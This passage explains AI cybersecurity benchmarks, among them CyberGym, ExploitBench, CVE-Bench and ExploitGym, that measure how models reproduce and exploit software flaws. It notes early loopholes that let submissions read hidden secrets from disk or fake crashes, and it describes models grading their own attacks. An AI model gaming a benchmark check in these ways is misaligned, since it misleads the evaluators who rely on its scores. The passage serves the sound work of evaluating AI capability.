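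ExploitBench has stronger protection against shortcuts. Its checks use secret values that change each time, and a flag counts only if the model's program passes all three rounds. Lee and Brumley also closed two loopholes from early prototypes, in which a submission could read the secrets from disk or fake a crash.

### What a crash doesn't settle

An input that crashes the old version but not the new one is very good evidence that the old version has a flaw that somebody can trigger. It doesn't determine the flaw's CWE. For CVE-2022-1160, the Vim flaw, the sanitizer report is enough to rule out the NVD's label, but it describes only the symptom, so someone still has to read the code to find the cause.

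A crash doesn't determine a flaw's severity. OSS-Fuzz feeds inputs to a program through a small test program, whereas a CVSS score depends on what access an attacker would need in real use and what damage would follow. ExploitBench comes closer to measuring severity because it shows how much control a model can gain, but it doesn't produce a CVSS score. CVE-Bench uses the NVD's severity scores to choose its tasks, so mistakes in those scores affect which flaws it includes.

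These tests also cannot show that code is safe, because a model may fail to trigger a flaw that is there. Every task in CyberGym and SEC-bench contains a known flaw, and a model can try many inputs without losing points for failures. A high score therefore shows that a model can confirm flaws, but not how often it would report flaws in sound code.

### Why memory errors dominate

CyberGym and SEC-bench cover only flaws that a sanitizer can detect, nearly all of them memory errors in C and C++. Cross-site scripting, the most common label in Nong and colleagues' audit, and missing permission checks don't cause crashes, so neither benchmark covers them. Race conditions, which depend on the exact timing of events, are hard to trigger on demand, so ARVO mostly leaves them out.

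Sanitizers can miss dangerous bugs even in C++ programs. Some V8 bugs make the engine translate JavaScript into the wrong machine code. Lee and Brumley found that these bugs rarely cause a crash that a sanitizer or a simple comparison of the two versions would catch.

The method also needs source code, a working build and a known fix, which excludes most commercial software. It can be used for web flaws, but this takes a lot of work. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues spent between 5 and 24 hours on each vulnerability in CVE-Bench, which helps to explain why it has 40 tasks while CyberGym has 1,507.

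*CWE-bench* (2026) gets more variety by deliberately inserting flaws into real open-source projects. Its 250 tasks cover 185 CWEs in eight programming languages. As with Juliet, the builders know which flaw they meant to add, but here the surrounding code is real. The inserted flaws may be easier or harder to find than those developers make by accident.

### Flaws that no database listed

Models sometimes find a real flaw other than the one in the task. In Wang and colleagues' tests, 759 inputs crashed the patched version of a program, and 35 of those also crashed the latest version. From those 35, the researchers identified nine previously unreported flaws, which had been in the code for at least 969 days on average.

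They then gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 the latest versions of 431 projects with no description of any flaw. GPT-4.1 found 7 new vulnerabilities and GPT-5 found 22. Both models found four of the same ones, so this test added 25 and brought the total to 34. The researchers had received only four CVE numbers when they wrote up the results.

The nine flaws that models found during the CyberGym benchmark earned no points. This is fair because the task was to reproduce a particular vulnerability, but the score therefore understates what a model found.

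CVE-Bench, by contrast, gives full credit for any of the eight outcomes, whichever flaw the model used, even an unrecorded one. This suits a test of whether a model can break into an application, but it weakens the link between the score and the 40 CVEs.

ExploitGym, a follow-on to CyberGym, asks a model to turn a given flaw into a working attack. A language model then checks whether the attack used that flaw. In Anthropic's tests, each model judged its own attacks. The benchmark's developers had validated this judging method against expert-reviewed cases, but a model that misunderstood which flaw it had used might repeat the mistake as a judge.

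Anthropic also has an internal test that doesn't require a match with any recorded flaw. The model gets a fully patched build of an open-source program and scores at least 0.2 out of 1 for any memory-safety crash. Mythos 5.1 scored above zero in 78.7% of trials. One bug can cause several crashes, so this result isn't a count of new vulnerabilities.

Some of the flaws that models find would not trigger any sanitizer. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes one that let an app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them on an up-to-date mobile device. GPT-6 Astra found the flaw by studying the system's components, then confirmed it on its own test databases before changing the target message. The changed message was the evidence of the flaw, so no crash was needed.
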